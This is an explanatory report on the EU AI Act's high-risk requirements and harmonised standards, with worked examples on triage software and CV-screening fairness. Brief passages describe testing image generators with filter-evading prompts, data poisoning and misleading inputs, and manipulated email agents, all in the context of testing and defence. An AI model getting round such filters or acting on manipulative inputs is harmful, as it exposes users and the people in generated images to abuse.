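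Four raters with backgrounds in AI engineering and research sorted the 87 requirements into three groups, weighting their votes by how confident they were. They classed 40 (46%) as prescribing a process, 20 (23%) as prescribing documentation and 27 (31%) as directly addressing a risk specific to AI. All 18 requirements in Article 9 are about process, whereas 11 of the 19 in Article 10, 8 of the 12 in Article 14 and 6 of the 8 in Article 15 directly address risks specific to AI.

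Two researchers used the raters' notes to compile a list of 40 sources of risk, including unrepresentative data, automation bias and data poisoning. A provider can start from this list, but Article 9 requires it to look for other foreseeable risks too. The list omits distribution shift, which occurs when a system is used on data unlike its training data. The tuberculosis study tested this problem, and the rule in Article 10 about geographical setting covers part of it.

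The raters agreed substantially overall (0.69 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but least on the AI-risk group (0.61), on which the main finding depends. They all came from the same institution and none took part as a legal expert, so, as Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge, their agreement shows that their ratings were consistent, not that they were correct. The count also gives equal weight to a duty to state the provider's address and a duty to make the system robust. Three of the 40 risks concern sensitive personal data and come from the paragraph of Article 10 that the Omnibus has since deleted and replaced with Article 4a.

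The result still matters for checking compliance. An inspector can fairly easily tell whether the CV firm has a risk management procedure, a technical file and a logging function. Whether the tool is good enough for the people it ranks depends mostly on the smaller group of requirements, which contain many of the open words.

### A ban that names the outcome

The 2026 prohibition on AI that makes child sexual abuse material, or intimate images without consent, closely defines the unacceptable result and lets the provider decide how to avoid it, whereas Articles 9 to 15 prescribe steps and leave the acceptable result open. The ban on intimate images covers only realistic depictions. The European Parliament and Council explain that a depiction can be realistic even if the scene around it is not, but that cartoonish bodies do not count. The ban covers making an existing intimate picture more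 revealing, but not brightening it.

If a provider does not intend its system for such material, the ban applies only if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Whether the outcome is foreseeable depends on the system's design, training, architecture, capabilities and user-facing functions. The safeguards must also correct misuse that the provider observes or others report.

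Besides refusal training and filtering, Recital 12 of the Omnibus names data cleaning, guardrails that check prompts while the system is running, and ways for people to report abuse. What counts as a reasonable correction may depend on how the provider released the system, for example as open source.

To test an image generator, an assessor could enter the prompts that a malicious user would foreseeably try, including simple tricks to get round the filters, and record the results. Testing for child sexual abuse material could itself be a crime, so the legislators state that the ban should not prevent legitimate testing where national law provides a defence.

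Here too, some terms are open to interpretation. Nobody has specified how often an outcome must recur to be "reproducible", and safeguards that do not prevent the outcome need only "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. Still, the provider of an image generator knows which outputs count as failures and that fewer are always better. The provider of the CV tool, by contrast, often has to accept more of one error to get less of another, and must decide which matters more. Choosing a fairness measure raises the same difficulty.

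This may help explain why the ban takes effect in December 2026 although no harmonised standard supports it, while the legislators postponed the high-risk rules partly because standards were missing. Urgency is another explanation, since "nudification" apps were already widely used.

### The argument over open wording

Supporters of open wording can point to the range of systems that Articles 9 to 15 cover, from exam grading to border control. A rule that every system must find 90% of relevant cases might be too lax for cancer detection and unattainable for recruitment. Numbers also go out of date quickly. Tamponi and colleagues note that benchmarks, the shared tests developers use to compare systems, can become obsolete within months, whereas the meaning of "appropriate" can change with the state of the art without an amendment. Open wording also lets an authority act against a provider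 whose system meets a numerical target but still harms people.

Leaving the requirement open creates uncertainty for providers. The CV firm may learn that 75% recall was too low only when an authority objects, perhaps after it has sold the tool to hundreds of employers. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found no adopted standards, guidelines or case law that clarify the accuracy requirement, so the firm cannot check how other tools were judged. These researchers fear that providers will rely on superficial tests, and Tamponi and colleagues have the same worry about robustness.

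Open wording also passes choices from legislators to other people. If the firm optimises for a short, precise shortlist, its engineers have decided that employers' time matters more than some suitable applicants' chances. A standards committee, an inspector or a judge could make that decision instead. The elected parliament has not made it, and the applicants have no part in it. Defenders of open wording can rightly answer that legislators are badly placed to choose a recall rate for recruitment software.

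The argument that the law must outlast changes in technology only justifies leaving out the numbers. The rule that two people must confirm a biometric match and the duty to fix thresholds before testing contain no error rates, apply to any technology, and are easy to check. Legislators could write more rules of this kind, such as a requirement that providers publish their pass marks and the reasons for them. That requirement would outlast changes in technology as well as the word "appropriate" does. At present, providers put those reasons in the technical file, which authorities can see but rejected applicants cannot.

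## How a harmonised standard is made

When a term in the AI Act is open to interpretation, a harmonised standard that covers the point can help a provider interpret it. EN 18286, the only harmonised standard to have taken effect by October 2026, covers quality management systems, which are the written procedures and responsibilities through which a company controls its work. Article 17 of the Act requires every provider of a high-risk AI system to have one. The standard gained legal effect nearly 41 months after the Commission's first order.

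Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012, the EU's general law on standardisation, governs the Commission's part in this process, and the internal regulations of CEN and CENELEC govern the drafting and voting. The dates in the table come mainly from the European Parliament's researchers and from Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation.

| Step | Who decides | EN 18286 | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
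| Standardisation request | Commission | May 2023, replaced in June 2025 | CEN or CENELEC refuses |
| Draft | Working group of JTC 21 | Agreed on 14 October 2025 | The experts cannot agree |
| Public enquiry | National standards bodies | Closed on 22 January 2026 | They vote against the draft |
| Approval | National standards bodies | Adopted on 12 July 2026 | They reject the final text |
| Assessment and citation | Commission | In force on 14 October 2026 | The Commission finds the text inadequate |
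| Formal objection | Commission, if Parliament or a member state objects | None known | Not applicable |

### The Commission's order

The European Commission issued its first standardisation request more than a year before the AI Act became law, so JTC 21 began by writing standards for a proposal that could still change. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced that request with one that matches the final Act. It also set a new deadline, because CEN and CENELEC had reported "significant delays" in September 2024.

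"Order" is a slightly misleading word, because Regulation 1025/2012 lets CEN and CENELEC refuse a request. They accepted the first one.

The request lists ten subjects, and quality management is the ninth. It leaves the technical content to the standards bodies but sets conditions for it. Where applicable, the standards must include testing methods and "objectively verifiable criteria". They must not contradict the Act's definitions, and "risk" must mean the probability of harm combined with its severity. They may build on international standards only if those standards are compatible with the Act's purpose and approach. CEN and CENELEC must report on progress every three months. The request expires on 28 February 2027.

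### Drafting in JTC 21

JTC 21 has five working groups. The second, on "operational aspects", wrote EN 18286 under a convenor from Small Business Standards, an EU-funded organisation that represents smaller firms. Seven Commission officials have registered as observers. They explain the law and comment on drafts but have no vote.

In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) told Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, that it was not responsible for what the standards organisations produce or how they produce it, and could only decide whether to endorse the result. The group complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. In its reply of February 2026, the European Commission accepted that it must monitor the drafting in detail, but maintained that it may not interfere in the technical substance if the procedure is lawful and the content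 matches the Act.

The working group had to write a European text for Article 17, although an international standard for AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42001, already existed in 2023 and adopting it would have saved much of the work. The Commission had examined that standard and ruled it unsuitable because its understanding of risk and its overall objective differ fundamentally from the Act's.

Bisconti and Galisai explain that drafters use a controlled vocabulary. "Shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. If a clause states that a provider *should* review its procedures every year, a provider that reviews them every three years still complies with the standard.

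Outsiders see little of this until the public enquiry. CEN and CENELEC share working documents only with the bodies that take part, and their code of conduct forbids participants to reveal who said what. The Commission argues that releasing preparatory papers would harm the organisations' commercial interests. In April 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked in a letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, whether the Commission has legal means to demand more openness during drafting. Her *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, published in November 2026, shows that she was not satisfied with the existing arrangements.

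### The annex that maps clauses to articles

Every candidate harmonised standard needs an annex, known as Annex Z or ZA, that lists which clauses support which provisions of the law. Without it, a company cannot tell what the presumption of conformity covers. For example, the enquiry draft of EN 18286 has a clause on data management followed by one on environmental sustainability. The annex has to make clear whether a provider must comply with both to benefit from the presumption under the Act.

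The Commission's request sets detailed rules for this annex. If a standard covers a legal requirement only in part, the annex must identify what is missing. If the standard defines a term differently from the Act, the annex must state that the Act's definition prevails. A clause that only refers to another standard may not be presented as covering the legal requirements that the other standard addresses. This last rule prevents a standard from gaining legal effect through a document that the Commission has not assessed.

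In the enquiry draft of EN 18286, the annex takes up about two pages near the end. CEN labels it "informative", which normally means that it adds no requirements, but it still has considerable legal weight. Bisconti and Galisai argue that the annex's mapping should be traceable clause by clause, and warn that a vague mapping weakens the presumption of conformity and invites litigation.

### What the Commission checks

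Once CEN and CENELEC deliver a standard, the Commission must judge whether it fulfils the request and satisfies the legal requirements that it aims to cover. It uses a checklist agreed with CEN-CENELEC, whose main criteria are:

- The requirements are coherent with EU law and do not interpret it or repeat it unsuitably.
- The wording is clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices.
- The tests are reproducible and appropriate, so that compliance is objectively verifiable.
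- The requirements concern the design and properties of the product, not the company or its competence and resources.

The criteria on interpretation and clarity conflict. The Act requires "appropriate" accuracy. A standard that repeated the word would leave the required level unclear, while one that set a single number for every system would come close to interpreting the law. For accuracy, the Commission's request suggests a middle course of requiring providers to select, declare, measure and validate their own metrics. This specifies the procedure but lets each provider decide what result is acceptable.

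Tests are harder to reproduce for an AI system than for a toy. The same model can give different outputs to the same input, as Bisconti and Galisai point out, and a laboratory that fixes every setting to prevent this is often no longer testing the system as people use it. They propose defining reproducibility as the stability of measured properties. Two laboratories could get different answers from the system, but their measured error rates would have to agree within a stated margin.

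Taken literally, the last criterion would have ruled out EN 18286. Its enquiry draft has clauses entitled "Resources" and "Competence", subjects the checklist tells drafters to avoid. The Commission cited the standard anyway, with good reason, because Article 17 itself regulates the company. The criterion also fits poorly with the rest of the Act's high-risk requirements, most of which Schnitzer and colleagues classed as rules about process or documentation.

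Outside consultants normally help the Commission with these checks. For AI, it decided to rely on its own staff in the AI Office, with support from the Joint Research Centre, its scientific service. Five of its seven observers in JTC 21 come from the AI Office unit for regulation and compliance, which also supplies staff for the assessment. The Commission argues that observers who follow the drafting can spot problems early, whereas late rejections were common when it depended on outside consultants. But officials may find it hard to reject a text that their colleagues have been commenting on for years.

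### Citation and formal objections

The Commission cited EN 18286 in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. According to *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, a provider that implements the standard is now presumed to meet Article 17. The presumption does not cover the requirements for accuracy, data or human oversight, so a firm could have excellent procedures and still sell a system that breaches Article 15. The benefit is theoretical until December 2027, when the high-risk rules begin to apply.

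Parliament or a member state can challenge a cited standard under Article 11 of Regulation 1025/2012 if it believes the standard does not entirely satisfy the law. The Commission then decides whether to keep the reference, keep it with a restriction or withdraw it. A restriction might, for instance, exclude one weak clause from the presumption of conformity. If the Commission withdraws the reference, the presumption ends, but companies can still use the standard as good practice.

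Companies, trade unions and campaign groups have no equivalent power, so the public enquiry is their main formal chance to object. The procedure also has the Commission review its own earlier decision, which gives it an incentive to defend the citation, although a government or Parliament can make an objection politically hard to ignore.

### Why the standards are late

CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025 and then the new one of 31 August 2025. The second deadline was barely realistic because the Commission set it less than ten weeks in advance, and the public enquiry on another JTC 21 draft, about the competence of AI ethicists, lasted twelve weeks. A draft that had not already entered its enquiry could not have met the deadline by the ordinary route.

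The Commission had known since February 2025 how far the drafts were from completion. About a dozen of its officials reviewed all of them against the checklist and found that the main faults were in the level of detail of the technical requirements, the way the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The Commission's reply to the Ombudsman describes these faults only in general terms. One example of poor fit is the enquiry draft of EN 18286, which referred readers to a risk management standard for more information on fundamental rights when that standard was still a working draft.

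Progress elsewhere was slow, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) publishes with a JTC 21 task group. In November 2025 the risk management experts were still dealing with requests to reconsider parts of their draft. The group responsible for data quality and bias expected working drafts in December, more than three months after the deadline for finished standards. Another group had just received approval to split its "trustworthiness framework" into two parts with new scopes. The split is consistent with the Commission's criticism of structure and scope, though the newsletter does not connect the two.

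The delay has several plausible causes, and nobody has measured how much each contributed. The law changed while the experts were writing the standards. The Commission calls the subject technically complex and novel, and Bisconti and Galisai regard methods for evaluating AI as immature. Consensus also takes time when many interests are represented. The working group on quality management did reach unanimous agreement, but only in October 2025.

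### The decision to skip the formal vote

In the ordinary procedure, national standards bodies from 34 countries receive the draft, and interested parties comment through them during the enquiry. The national bodies then hold a formal vote on whether to accept the resulting version, and final ratification follows.

On 30 September 2025 the technical board of CEN and CENELEC postponed new JTC 21 projects that had no direct link to the Commission's request. Two weeks later it went further. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes an "exceptional package" with two main measures:

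- A small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and only then send them to the working groups for information and final comments.
- A draft with a positive enquiry could go straight to publication without a formal vote. JTC 21 would deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version.

EN 18286 seems to have been eligible for the shortcut, because its enquiry followed the decision, but it probably did not use it. CEN's catalogue record, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), lists the stage "Closure of Vote - Formal Approval" as completed on 11 June 2026, twenty weeks after the enquiry closed. That left time to revise the text and hold a ballot. The scope in the catalogue also differs slightly from the scope in the enquiry draft, which weakly suggests that the text changed, although catalogue summaries are sometimes out of date. This evidence is not conclusive,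 because a stage code does not record votes cast. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the publication on 30 July.

### Speed against consensus

CEN-CENELEC defends the package as a temporary response to an urgent demand. When the board decided, the high-risk rules were due to apply in less than ten months. The enquiry stays open to everyone, the national bodies still vote in it, and JTC 21 is supposed to start on an improved version right after publication. The Commission also assesses the text before it gains legal effect. On this view, it is better to have an imperfect standard before companies must comply than a good one afterwards.

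The argument against the shortcut is that the enquiry has little effect on the first version. If a consumer group finds a serious gap in a draft but most national bodies vote in favour, CEN publishes the standard with the gap in it. If the Commission misses the gap too, authorities must presume that every company following the standard complies with the law, and the consumer group has to wait for the next version. Companies may then have to rebuild their procedures when that version appears. The ETUC newsletter reports that some experts in the working groups expressed concerns, and that the chair of JTC 21 prepared an implementation plan that takes them into account.

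The history of EN 18286 suggests that skipping the vote was the wrong way to save time. Almost 29 of its 41 months had passed before the working group agreed on a draft, and skipping the vote could have saved only part of the twenty weeks after the enquiry. The small drafting group addresses the stage where the delay arose. It is also easier to defend, as long as a real enquiry and a vote follow, because the national bodies can then still correct the group's mistakes.

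The postponement of the high-risk rules has also removed much of the urgency, but companies still need time to put a standard into practice before December 2027, and the Commission took about three months to cite EN 18286 after its adoption. CEN and CENELEC aimed to have the accelerated standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. Unless the Commission extends or replaces its formal request, the request will lapse in February 2027, possibly before the experts have fulfilled it.

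### Common specifications as a fallback

Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission bypass the standards bodies by adopting common specifications. In February 2026, after both deadlines had been missed, the Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning any. It valued a process that reflects the state of the art and a consensus of industry and society, and noted that any alternative would have to be ready by the time the rules applied. Instead, it was considering guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider common specifications if it found the finished standards unsatisfactory.

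Guidance is quicker to write, but a company that follows it still has to prove its compliance without the presumption of conformity. Common specifications would make the Commission responsible for the technical choices it says belong to the standards organisations, and it might need many of the same experts to make them. The practical argument for leaving the work in JTC 21 is strong.

However, this reluctance puts the Commission under pressure to accept a mediocre standard, especially close to the date on which the rules apply. Its main power over a finished standard is to refuse to cite it, and refusal leaves companies with nothing to follow unless an alternative is ready. The Commission could reduce the pressure by drafting common specifications now for the two or three subjects that are furthest behind, and dropping them if JTC 21 delivers the standards. The postponement gives it more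 than a year to do so, time it did not have when it answered the Ombudsman.

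## What the first AI standards contain

EN 18286 covers how a provider organises its own work. Six further standards, all still drafts, will cover the AI systems themselves, including their risks, accuracy and logs.

National standards bodies sell these texts. The free samples usually include the contents list, introduction, scope and some definitions, but leave out most of the requirements. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the German catalogue entry for the risk management draft, lists it from €173.40. Little more than the scope is public for drafts that have not reached public enquiry.

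The table combines information from the standards bodies' catalogues and a February 2026 ETUC newsletter. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives the last quarter of 2026 as a general target for the accelerated drafts. "prEN" marks a draft.

| Standard | Subject | Article of the AI Act | Latest known stage in December 2026 | Planned publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
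| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 | In force since 14 October 2026 | Published in July 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Public enquiry; German comment period closed on 11 November 2026 | Last quarter of 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | 12 | Public enquiry, opened on 28 May 2026 | 30 May 2027 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | 15 | About to go to the Commission before enquiry (February 2026) | Last quarter of 2026 |
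| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | Public enquiry, opened on 7 May 2026 | 12 January 2027 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | 10 | In drafting; due at the Commission by 15 June 2026 | Last quarter of 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Data quality | 10 | In drafting; due at the Commission by 15 June 2026 | Last quarter of 2026 |

The general target looks unrealistic for the risk management standard, because Germans could still comment on the draft halfway through that quarter. If the logging standard appears on its planned date, providers will have about six months to apply it before the high-risk rules begin.

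### Quality management in EN 18286

In the introduction to the enquiry draft of EN 18286, CEN explains "quality" as compliance with all the AI Act's requirements for providers. Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, notes that this surprises people who do not know regulatory quality systems. For example, a firm that sells hospitals software for sorting emergency patients by urgency could fail the standard because it had no procedure for reporting serious incidents, even if its software were more accurate than any rival's.

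Under the enquiry draft, a provider identifies every legal requirement that applies to each of its systems and then chooses how to meet each one, for example by following a harmonised standard. Other clauses cover management's responsibilities, staff competence, design, testing, suppliers, changes to a system and monitoring after the sale. If the triage software relies on another company's language model, for instance, the firm needs a way to learn of updates to that model and decide whether to repeat its tests.

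The firm does not need separate procedures for this. Makers of medical devices commonly follow ISO 13485, an international quality standard, and CEN recommends building the new requirements into their existing processes. According to Smith, the draft has no special rules for small companies, but the drafters made some effort to avoid requirements that would not suit them.

The final text may differ from this draft because EN 18286 failed its public enquiry. The ETUC reports that the draft received too little support, both by number of national members and by population-weighted vote, and that it drew 1,288 comments. Because it failed the enquiry, it could not skip the formal vote.

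### Why ISO/IEC 42001 does not fit

The European Commission ruled out the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17 without explaining in detail how the standard's concept of risk and overall objective differ from the Act's.

According to Nannini and colleagues, ISO/IEC 42001 deals with risk to the organisation, whereas EN 18286 deals with risk to people outside it. For example, triage software that misses heart attacks exposes its maker to lawsuits and lost contracts. The maker can reduce that risk by buying insurance, but this does nothing for the patients. To reduce risk in the AI Act's sense, the maker has to make the harm less likely or less severe. ISO/IEC 42001 does also require an assessment of a system's impact on individuals, which the organisation then considers as part of its own risk assessment.

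ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation pursue its own objectives for AI, so the organisation selects measures from a list of controls according to its needs. EN 18286 helps a provider comply with a particular law, and Smith explains that a harmonised standard may not leave providers this kind of arbitrary choice.

JTC 21 put ISO/IEC 42001 to an enquiry in early 2026 so that CEN and CENELEC could adopt it as a European standard, but they do not intend it to be harmonised under the AI Act. A hospital could easily and wrongly take a supplier's certificate to the European version as evidence that the supplier complies with Article 17. Certified companies can still reuse some of their work, because an annex to the EN 18286 draft shows which of its clauses correspond to those of ISO/IEC 42001.

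### Risk management, step by step

CEN-CENELEC's draft standard *AI Risk Management* (2026) adapts a method that makers of medical devices and other products already use. Harm means injury, damage to health or interference with fundamental rights. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation is a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard.

The triage software illustrates the method. It reads a patient's symptoms and vital signs on arrival and assigns an urgency level, which a nurse can change. The steps below follow the draft, but the figures and safety measures are invented.

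The firm needs criteria for acceptable risk before it can judge its results. It decides that delays caused by the software may seriously harm at most 2 in every 100,000 emergency patients, because it estimates that delays harm that many when nurses work without the software. According to its scope, the draft requires "objective criteria for risk acceptability but does not specify acceptable risk levels". The firm must therefore choose the limit itself and support it with evidence. The draft also provides for updating the criteria, so an assessor should check whether the firm relaxed its limit after a poor test result.

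**Hazard identification.** The software learned mainly from patients with chest pain, and it rates some heart attacks without chest pain as minor. The hazardous situation arises when a nurse accepts the rating and the patient stays in the waiting room. The harm is death or permanent heart damage. The firm must also consider foreseeable misuse, such as a hospital that lets the software sort patients at night without a nurse.

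**Risk estimation.** A hospital treats 50,000 emergency patients a year, of whom 400 have a heart attack. The software rates the urgency of 40 of these cases too low. Nurses notice half of the errors, and the delay seriously harms one in ten of the other 20 patients. That is two patients a year, or 4 per 100,000, which is double the limit.

The draft ranks the ways to control a risk, and Article 9 of the Act starts with design, so the firm first retrains the software on more cases of heart attack without chest pain. This reduces the errors from 40 to 24. The firm then adds a rule that certain patients get an electrocardiogram, a quick test of the heart's electrical activity, whatever rating the software gives them. The rule catches half of the remaining errors.

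| Patients per year | First version | After controls |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks | 400 | 400 |
| Rated too low by the software | 40 | 24 |
| Still missed after the electrocardiogram rule | 40 (no rule yet) | 12 |
| Still missed after the nurse's check | 20 | 6 |
| Seriously harmed by the delay | 2 | 0.6 |
| Seriously harmed per 100,000 emergency patients | 4 | 1.2 |

The remaining risk is now below the firm's limit, but this assumes that nurses notice half of the errors. If they trusted the software so much that they noticed only one in ten, the risk would be about 2.2 per 100,000, which is above the limit. The firm could check the assumption by testing the software under real conditions, which the draft covers in a separate clause. It must then judge the combined risk from all hazards, including delays for other patients when staff are busy with extra electrocardiograms.

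After the sale, the firm collects and reviews information from hospitals. If nurses notice fewer errors than expected, the firm has to estimate the risk again and may need further controls.

The draft sets the order of the work, defines its terms and specifies which records the firm must keep. The firm chooses every number, although it must take account of the state of the art. If other triage software on the market missed far fewer heart attacks, an assessor would have good reason to reject the firm's limit on missed cases.

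### Logging and human oversight

The logging draft is more definite. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) has a table of questions that determine how much a system must record and for how long. One question is whether a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm. If so, the provider must keep the logs until it is possible to identify the harm and trace its cause. A missed heart attack can do permanent damage, so this rule would apply to the triage software. The rule sets no number of days, but two firms with the same product would probably keep their logs for similar periods.

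The logs must also let an authority or the provider reconstruct how the system worked, and check that it matched the version on sale and stayed within its intended purpose. An "event" can include an expected change that does not happen, such as when a heart monitor stops sending readings.

According to the ETUC, this draft covered logging, transparency and human oversight in February 2026. By May, CEN-CENELEC had shortened its title to "Logging", and its contents list includes instructions for use but no clause on human oversight. The May draft on risk management still refers to it by the old title. JTC 21 may have moved the missing subjects to a separate document, but until that appears, providers have no draft to follow on human oversight (Article 14). The triage firm therefore has no draft standard for the nurse's check, which provides the least certain figure in its risk estimate.

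The mismatch matters because the drafts depend on each other. The risk management draft includes the logging standard in its requirements, and the logging draft does the same with the standards on risk and quality management. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a provider who relies on harmonised standards cannot properly apply one in isolation. A late standard can therefore delay the use of finished ones.

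### Accuracy, cybersecurity and data

The draft on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, will rely on supporting standards for particular technologies. One describes how to evaluate systems that process language, another covers computer vision, and a third tasks such as classification. They should help the triage firm choose and calculate a measure of missed cases, but a measure alone does not determine how many missed cases are too many.

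CEN's cybersecurity draft covers five problems: poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to mislead the system, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model itself. For each, it has clauses on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the problem. It also has clauses on testing and acceptance criteria, and its scope includes objective criteria for judging whether a measure is adequate. But if a technique is "not reasonably attainable", the provider may use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. This is sensible while the methods are immature, though it lets the provider avoid the hardest requirements by justifying an alternative.

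Threats related to generative AI, including large language models, take up only about a page, judging by the contents list. That seems thin, given that many AI agents run on such models. Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent's restrictions must be enforced outside the model, because a prompt telling the model not to delete files is not a security control. An agent that summarises email, for example, should have permission only to read messages, so that it cannot delete them even if someone manipulates it.

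The data draft, prEN 18284, will define measures of whether datasets are representative, relevant, complete and correct. The bias draft, prEN 18283, covers bias from the data and the algorithm's design, but only if the provider or deployer did not intend it. A triage system designed to give older patients priority would apparently fall outside this draft, so the firm would have to address any unfairness through its risk management. The bias draft also includes fairness measures, which raise other difficulties.

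### Procedures or results

Critics object that standards of this kind govern how a company works rather than how well its product performs. The triage firm's software seriously harms 1.2 patients per 100,000. Suppose a competitor sets a limit of 5, documents its reasons and sells software with a rate of 4. Both firms could have followed the same procedure, and a hospital comparing their declarations of conformity would not learn that the competitor's product seriously harms more than three times as many patients.

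An authority could challenge the competitor's limit by showing that the evidence for it is weak or that the competitor ignored the state of the art. But the standard gives no figure, so the authority would have to decide for itself what level of risk is acceptable in emergency medicine. Supporters also describe EN 18286 in terms of procedure. The consumer organisation ANEC, which contributed to the standard, values how it translates legal requirements into "practical processes which can be verified", according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

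The drafters can reasonably reply, as defenders of the Act's open wording do, that one text has to serve every high-risk use and that no single limit makes sense for both a wrong grade and a missed heart attack. Article 9 also prescribes a process rather than a result.

This reply explains why a general standard contains no common number, but not why there should be no numbers at all. Doctors and engineers could agree on a maximum rate of missed heart attacks for triage software and put it in a standard for that product alone. The supporting standards on accuracy would not do this, because they are divided by technology. A language system that sorts patients and one that sorts customer complaints could be evaluated with the same methods, even though their errors have very different consequences.

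Standards for individual uses would need many more experts, and JTC 21 has struggled to finish seven general ones. A general rule about results that contains no number would take less work. For example, it could require that a system that takes over a task from people not cause more serious harm than they did. The triage firm chose its limit this way, and the same test could apply to exam grading. It would not help where nobody did the task before, and it would be too lenient where the people were overworked and making many mistakes.

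## Writing fundamental rights as technical requirements

The maker of triage software can count missed heart attacks and set a limit on them. The AI Act requires providers to manage risks to fundamental rights in much the same way. Fundamental rights are the basic protections in the EU's Charter, such as privacy, human dignity and freedom from discrimination. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* points out that the EU had never before used harmonised standards and the CE marking to show that products comply with such rights. Non-discrimination is probably the easiest of these rights to specify, because a tester can compare how a system treats different groups of people.

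### Equal error rates, unequal results

Suppose an employer uses the CV-screening tool to decide whom to interview. Of the 200 applicants, 100 belong to ethnic group A and 100 to ethnic group B. In group A 50 are qualified, and in group B only 30, perhaps because fewer people in group B could afford a training course the job requires. The tool applies the same pass mark to everyone. In both groups it accepts 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones.

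From group A the tool selects 40 qualified and 5 unqualified people. From group B it selects 24 qualified and 7 unqualified people. A tester could judge its fairness in at least three ways:

| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates: share of qualified / unqualified applicants accepted | 80% / 10% | 80% / 10% |
| Selection rate: share of all applicants accepted | 45% | 31% |
| Precision: share of those accepted who are qualified | 89% | 77% |

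An applicant from group B can complain that the tool selects people from her group at only 0.69 times the rate for group A, and the firm can reply that a qualified applicant has the same chance of being selected in either group; both are right. The employer will find that 7 of the 31 people it interviews from group B are unqualified, compared with 5 of the 45 from group A, and may start to distrust candidates from group B.

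### Why the measures conflict

Better engineering cannot remove this conflict. Let q be the share of a group's applicants who are qualified, t the share of qualified applicants the tool accepts, and f the share of unqualified applicants it accepts. Then:

selection rate = q × t + (1 − q) × f

If t and f are the same in both groups, the gap between the two selection rates is:

(q of group A − q of group B) × (t − f)

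In the example, the gap is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, or 14 people in every 100. When the groups differ in q, the gap disappears only if t equals f, but then the tool accepts unqualified people at the same rate as qualified ones and is useless. A perfect tool would widen the gap, because it would accept 50 people per 100 in group A and 30 per 100 in group B, a ratio of 0.6.

Precision depends on the number of qualified people accepted for each unqualified one. This ratio is q / (1 − q) × t / f, where q is the share of applicants who are qualified, t is the share of qualified applicants accepted, and f is the share of unqualified applicants accepted. In both groups, the tool multiplies the starting ratio of qualified to unqualified applicants by 8. The ratio goes from 1 to 1 to 8 to 1 in group A, and from 3 to 7 to 24 to 7 in group B. With equal error rates, the two groups can have the same precision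 only if the tool never accepts an unqualified person. Even then, a tool that missed some qualified people would select the two groups at different rates.

The firm could equalise a different measure by giving each group its own pass mark. The table gives invented but consistent figures for stricter and looser pass marks, with group A before the slash and group B after it.

| | Same pass mark | Equal selection rates | Equal precision |
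|---|---|---|---|
| People accepted | 45 / 31 | 38 / 38 | 45 / 18 |
| Qualified people among them | 40 / 24 | 35 / 27 | 40 / 16 |
| Ratio of selection rates, B to A | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Qualified applicants accepted | 80% / 80% | 70% / 90% | 80% / 53% |
| Unqualified applicants accepted | 10% / 10% | 6% / 16% | 10% / 3% |
| Precision | 89% / 77% | 92% / 71% | 89% / 89% |

Equal selection rates only slightly reduce the number of qualified people the employer gets, from 64 to 62. But the tool then rejects 15 qualified people from group A and only 3 from group B. With equal precision, it rejects 14 of the 30 qualified people in group B. Someone has to decide which of these results is fair.

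The calculation is also correct only if the firm knows who is qualified. Suppose managers used to undervalue foreign diplomas, so that 10 of the 70 "unqualified" people in group B could do the job. The tool accepts about one of these ten. Group B then has 40 qualified applicants, and the tool accepts 25 of them, or 62.5%, but the firm would still measure 80%. A tool can therefore pass a test of equal error rates because the test data reflect an old prejudice. The main advantage of selection rates is that they do not depend on anyone's judgement of who is qualified.

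### Who chooses the measure

The bias check in Article 10 concerns discrimination prohibited by EU law, but the Act does not specify which measure to use or how large a gap must be to count as bias. The draft standard on bias contains fairness measures, but no harmonised standard yet specifies which ones providers should use. In practice, providers choose the measure and set the pass mark when they plan their tests.

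The Act refers to prohibited discrimination, which EU equality law defines. Its directives cover discrimination in employment based on ethnic origin, sex, religion or belief, disability, age or sexual orientation. Direct discrimination means treating somebody less favourably because of such a characteristic. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

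The tool's common pass mark is a neutral rule, and a selection ratio of 0.69 could support a claim of indirect discrimination. EU law has no fixed ratio at which a disadvantage becomes unlawful. The employer could defend itself by showing that the tool measures ability to do the job, and equal error rates would help show this. The court would then consider whether the employer could have achieved its aim in a less harmful way.

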